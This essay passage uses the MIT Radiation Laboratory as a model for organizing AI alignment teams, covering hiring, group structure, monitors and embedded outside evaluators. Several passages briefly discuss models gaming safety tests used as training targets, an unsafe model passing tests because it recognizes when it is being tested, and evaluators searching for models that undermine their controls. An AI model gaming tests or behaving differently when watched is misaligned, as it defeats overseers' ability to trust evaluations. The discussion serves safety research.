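*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina, had already criticized such comparisons for AI in general. It argued that the bomb's builders had settled science, a narrow technical problem, many of the world's experts in one place, almost unlimited money and a terrifying enemy, and that AI had none of these. It was written several years before ChatGPT, and two of the five points are now much weaker. The largest AI companies now spend more on data centres in a year than the whole bomb project cost, though little of that goes to alignment. Fear has also grown. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be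 transparent*, reported that a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing its development.

Chessen and Martell (2025) preferred the Apollo programme as a model because it involved more of society, but they were discussing how America should build AGI, not how to make it safe. Gross and Sampat (2023) probably come closest to using the radar laboratory as a model. In *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects*, they argued that OSRD's wider programme is a better guide to some modern research problems than the atomic bomb project. Their main example was Covid-19, so applying their argument to alignment is an inference.

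### Objections to the four premises

The laboratory's growth is undisputed, although its number of scientists rose only about fortyfold. Its coherence is less certain, because most of the praise came from people who had run it, and some projects, such as the airborne gunsight, failed. But some evidence of coherence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The laboratory quickly converted bombers to hunt submarines, and nine of its divisions worked together on Project Cadillac. It could hardly have done either if its groups had drifted apart.

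The second premise is weaker because the laboratory had other advantages and TRE was equally fast with a different structure. The best reply is that the practices didn't have to be essential, as long as they removed obstacles that growth had created, and some visibly did. For example, hand-built early-warning radars reached England a year before General Electric expected to deliver any. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat similarly thought several parts of OSRD's overall approach were still useful in a crisis, but warned against generalizing too far from the war.

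Growth may also be the wrong problem to solve. OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked computing power, and better hiring would not have saved it. But a team that is small today might have to grow quickly. The online essay *Manhattan project for aligned AI* imagines leading AI scientists realizing very late that AGI is near and dangerous, and starting a crash project with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Whoever ran it would face the laboratory's problem of rapid growth within weeks. According to *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, people at AI companies already disagree about whether a company can hire lots of people without becoming bloated and hard to steer.

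The fourth premise is in the most trouble. Physicists understood nuclear fission before the bomb project began, and they understood radio waves long before they had a magnetron. One reader who commented on the crash-project essay boiled the uranium bomb down to a division:

T = M / r

where M is the critical mass of uranium-235, r is the rate at which a plant can separate it, and T is the time until there is enough for a bomb. Early estimates of the critical mass varied by a factor of ten, so T could have been anything from one year to ten. That is a lot of uncertainty, but everyone knew which number to measure. Nobody can write such a formula for alignment. The essay's own author doubted that even 40 of the best AI scientists, with all the money they wanted, could solve the problem in a few years without a clearer roadmap.

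Unlike the bomb project, the radar laboratory grew quickly without knowing most of what it would end up making. Its founders gave it three jobs in 1940, and by 1945 it had produced about 150 systems, most of which nobody had foreseen. But its staff could rely on Maxwell's equations whatever they were building, whereas alignment researchers are unsure of both their products and the science. The practices that helped the laboratory find out what its users needed should therefore transfer better than those that depended on known physics.

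### How big is a team of 200?

Growing from 20 people to 200 takes a little over three doublings, so the doubling times of the laboratory and of today's safety groups give a rough idea of how long that growth would take.

| Rate of growth | Doubling time | Time from 20 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation Laboratory, all employees, 1941 | 3.4 months | 11 months |
| Radiation Laboratory, scientists and engineers, 1940–45 | 10.5 months | 35 months |
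| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff | 11 months | 37 months |
| All technical AI safety researchers, 2022–25 | 36 months | 10 years |

If the laboratory grew at a steady rate in 1941, it reached 200 employees around the end of August. At that point it had no divisions and no branch in England, and the NDRC had not yet authorized its model shop. Much of what the laboratory is known for was a response to having several hundred or several thousand people. A manager with 200 people can borrow the laboratory's ideas but should be wary of copying the organization it built later. No alignment team seems to have tried the five practices together, so we can only guess from history how well they would work.

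### Recruiting through a neighbouring field

A shortage of recruits led the Microwave Committee to nuclear physicists. Alignment teams face the same kind of shortage, because the obvious recruits are machine-learning researchers and every AI company wants them. Alignment teams could also recruit from neighbouring fields, such as computer security, whose specialists are used to systems that somebody is trying to subvert, and experimental physics, where people spend years learning to tell a faint signal from a fault in the apparatus.

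A team growing from 20 people to 200 would have to hire more than 180, because some would leave along the way. If the growth took 35 months and the team lost people at the laboratory's highest possible rate, 27 a year for every hundred employed, about 60 would leave and the team would have to hire about 240. Twenty founders could not personally know that many good candidates, so they would have to ask the people they hired for more names, as Ernest Lawrence's recruits did.

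The laboratory's newcomers had the advantage of soon finding out whether they were any good at radar. When Ragnar Rollefson fixed a rotating joint, for example, the repair held. A reader of *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, an account of a new group in London, asked for an example of a practical safety problem, with an explanation of how experts would grade an answer, so that outsiders could find out whether they had a future in the field. A team that plans to hire physicists or security engineers should prepare a stock of such problems first. These would have to be questions that already have checkable answers, which may not be the most important ones.

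Recruiting through friends could harm an alignment team more than it harmed the laboratory, because friends may share the same ideas about which dangers are real, and experiments are unlikely to correct their mistakes soon.

### Building units around proven leaders

DuBridge and his colleagues created a new group only when they had an obvious leader for it. Following this rule would limit how fast an alignment team can grow. If half of a team's original 20 members are able and willing to lead, the team can have ten groups, each with 20 people once the team reaches 200. Groups of ten would require 20 leaders, as many as the entire original team.

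The London group, part of Arcadia Impact, shows how small a unit can be. After four months it had eight people and three main projects. It also works closely with the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, so its leaders have experienced colleagues nearby.

It is harder to tell who has proven themselves in alignment than it was in radar. The laboratory could judge a radar group leader by whether the group's set detected aircraft. An alignment researcher usually has papers and a reputation, but other people may disagree about whether the work made any model safer. It would be sensible to give more weight to results that another group has reproduced, or to tools that others have chosen to use. A company could also give a promising newcomer a small project before a large one, much as the laboratory did with Gerald Tape.

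Units that depend on one person can collapse when that person leaves, so every group should have a deputy ready to take over, as Lee Haworth was in the laboratory's indicator group. Problems that attract no leader are more dangerous for an alignment team than they were for DuBridge, because a radar that nobody built did no harm, but an alignment team might be ignoring the one failure that matters. The team should therefore keep a list of jobs without an owner and assign somebody to the most serious ones, even when there is no obvious leader.

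### Mixing component and system groups

In an alignment team, the components would be methods that several models can share. Separate groups might work on training methods, tests for bad behaviour, monitoring models as they run, interpreting what happens inside them, and security. A system group would combine these methods for one use, such as the coding agents a company runs on its own servers. The group's head would do the job of a project engineer at the laboratory and be responsible for the safety of the whole system.

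Dividing a team of 200 into five component groups and four system groups creates 20 links between component and system groups, far fewer than the 19,900 pairs of people in the team. A team of 20 has only 190 pairs and probably needs few formal groups.

The arrangement works if the components are separable, and in alignment some of them aren't. A better radar receiver did not make the antenna worse. But if the training group starts using the testing group's tests as targets, the model may learn to pass them without behaving any better elsewhere, and the tests will stop measuring what they used to. The testing group would not notice, because its scores would be going up. Cotra pointed out that outsiders already find it hard to tell whether companies' good scores came from using tests as training targets.

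So the two groups need a rule that the laboratory never needed. The testers should keep some tests secret from the people who train the model, and only the system group's head should see both sets of results. This restricts some of the free conversation that helped at MIT, which seems justified for tests but not for most other work.

### Keeping an in-house engineering shop

An alignment team's equivalent of the laboratory's model shop would be a group of software engineers who quickly build tools for the researchers and put early versions into use inside the company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes something like the product of such a shop, a platform called Hawk for running tests on AI models at very large scale. METR has released the code, and at least one government unit uses it.

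If crash production took about 12 per cent of the laboratory's money, the same share of a 200-person team would be 24 people. The right number might be smaller now that AI agents can write much of the code. It probably shouldn't be zero, because OpenAI's agents still failed at most of the harder engineering tasks, and someone has to notice when an agent has built the wrong thing.

Copying software is almost free, so an alignment team has no real counterpart to the fifteen months that the Army waited for its first factory-built SCR-584. It does have something like the problem of tolerances. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless actions. In a trial with 5,000 actions a day, it produces five false alarms, which one person can investigate in a morning. At 5 million actions a day, it produces 5,000, and people will start to ignore them. The researchers who designed the monitor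 may never learn this if they hand it over after the trial, which is a good reason to keep the shop close to them and let its engineers follow a tool into full use.

### Placing staff with users

AI companies have recently started something similar to the laboratory's field work. They let embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers, work inside the company with access to systems and documents that the public can't see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two reasons for doing this. First, until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model shortly before its release, when the company might already have been using it internally for months. Second, some of the danger depends on the company's own monitors and procedures, which a test of the model alone cannot reveal.

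On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had company equipment, a place to work, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them. Under the much tighter earlier terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal document for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have blocked publication entirely, though it removed nothing.

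Deeper access led to at least one disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July had posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep other developers from using the evidence to speed up their own work.

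OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside groups. Their tasks differ a good deal.

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will examine training, testing and use inside the company, and ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
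- Transluce will spend six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns by trial and error. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitors.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training.

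Sam Altman had promised outsiders "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but was glad the pilot existed and thought OpenAI had chosen its partners well. One especially awkward term he quotes bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

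Through its British Branch, the laboratory sent designers to live with the users, whereas embedded evaluators are outsiders who join the designers. In that respect, the evaluators are closer to the Army and Navy officers who had desks at MIT. But they have less leverage, because they can only publish a report, while the officers' services could refuse to buy a radar they disliked.

Evaluators also have to stay independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out anyone who owns shares in the company. The laboratory's field staff did not need this independence, because a bomber crew with a broken radar wanted somebody who could fix it and did not care who paid him. Of the four groups at OpenAI, Goodfire comes nearest to the field staff's role, because the main readers of its findings will be the researchers who can act on them. As Mowshowitz remarked, this looks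 a lot like contract work, as did most of what the laboratory's staff did at air bases.

An alignment team that wanted to copy the branch would therefore have to send its own members to sit with the people who train the models and those who run agents every day. The laboratory had about one person in thirty overseas. For a team of 200 that means six or seven people, and if each kept three to five colleagues busy at home, another 20 to 33 would work on the field staff's requests. The field staff would learn things that tests of the bare model miss. An agent is a model plus the software around it, and EconoTimes reported a related point from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that with better software a weaker model can outperform a stronger one.

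The company should also have outside evaluators, since its own staff can hardly be neutral about their employer, and a person who has spent a month repairing a monitor will find it hard to report that it is useless. Wartime secrecy kept radar from the Germans while British and American laboratories showed each other nearly everything, but a redaction meant to keep knowledge from a company's competitors also keeps it from their alignment teams.

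### What alignment teams still lack

Even a team that copied all five practices would lack four things that the laboratory could take for granted. The Army and Navy were, in effect, a single customer that wanted working radar, while alignment researchers answer to managers, product teams, governments and the public, who want different things. AI Forge, a new research programme from the US science-funding agency NSF and the defence research agency DARPA, could become a partial exception, as it seeks AI that is more reliable and easier for its operators to understand. The war also gave everyone the same deadline, whereas nobody knows when a model will be dangerous enough for today's methods to fail. Radar engineers agreed on their problems, but Cotra calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and notes that it has no settled way to measure whether a system might try to seize control.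 Most importantly, the laboratory could use echoes to check its work. A radar that picked up the water tank north of Boston was working, but an AI model can pass a safety test without being safe. Suppose that a safe model passes a test 99 per cent of the time, and that an unsafe one passes 90 per cent of the time because it can often tell that it is being tested. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should be only 52 per cent sure, after a pass, that the model is safe.

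### The case for small independent groups

If researchers don't yet know which approach will work, it may be a mistake to put 200 of them under one director. Splitting them up allows more attempts. With n independent groups, each of which has a chance p of finding a good method, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If twenty groups of ten people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent. A single team would have to be very good to beat that. An opinion piece in the Las Vegas Review-Journal called for a Manhattan Project-style initiative that would spend much more on neglected approaches to alignment and pursue many unusual ones at once.

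Radar's history supports the case for small research groups better than their advocates seem to have noticed. Randall and Boot's small university group produced the magnetron, while the Microwave Committee, which had the support of America's largest electrical companies, failed to find a good enough transmitter. The laboratory exploited the magnetron very well, but there is little reason to think it would have invented it. Its leaders left much of the speculative work on 1-centimetre radar to the separate group at Columbia.

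But the formula overstates small groups' chances because it assumes that they fail independently. If twenty groups read the same papers and share the same mistaken assumption, they will all fail together, and the chance that any of them succeeds could be close to 5 per cent. They may also lack the means to try. Randall and Boot needed a workshop and a magnet, but a group of ten outside an AI company usually can't inspect the company's best models or afford large experiments, and some ideas can only be tested that way.

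In *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, Gross and Sampat (2021) describe the choice between concentrated and distributed funding as one of the main trade-offs in a crisis. For alignment, the better choice probably depends on the task. A large team like the laboratory's suits running monitors on millions of agent actions a day, or testing every new model before the company's staff start using it, because that work requires people who share tools and can agree on priorities quickly. Finding out whether a model that behaves well is hiding something is still more like the search for a transmitter in 1940, so money for it would be better spent on many small groups, provided that companies give them models to study.
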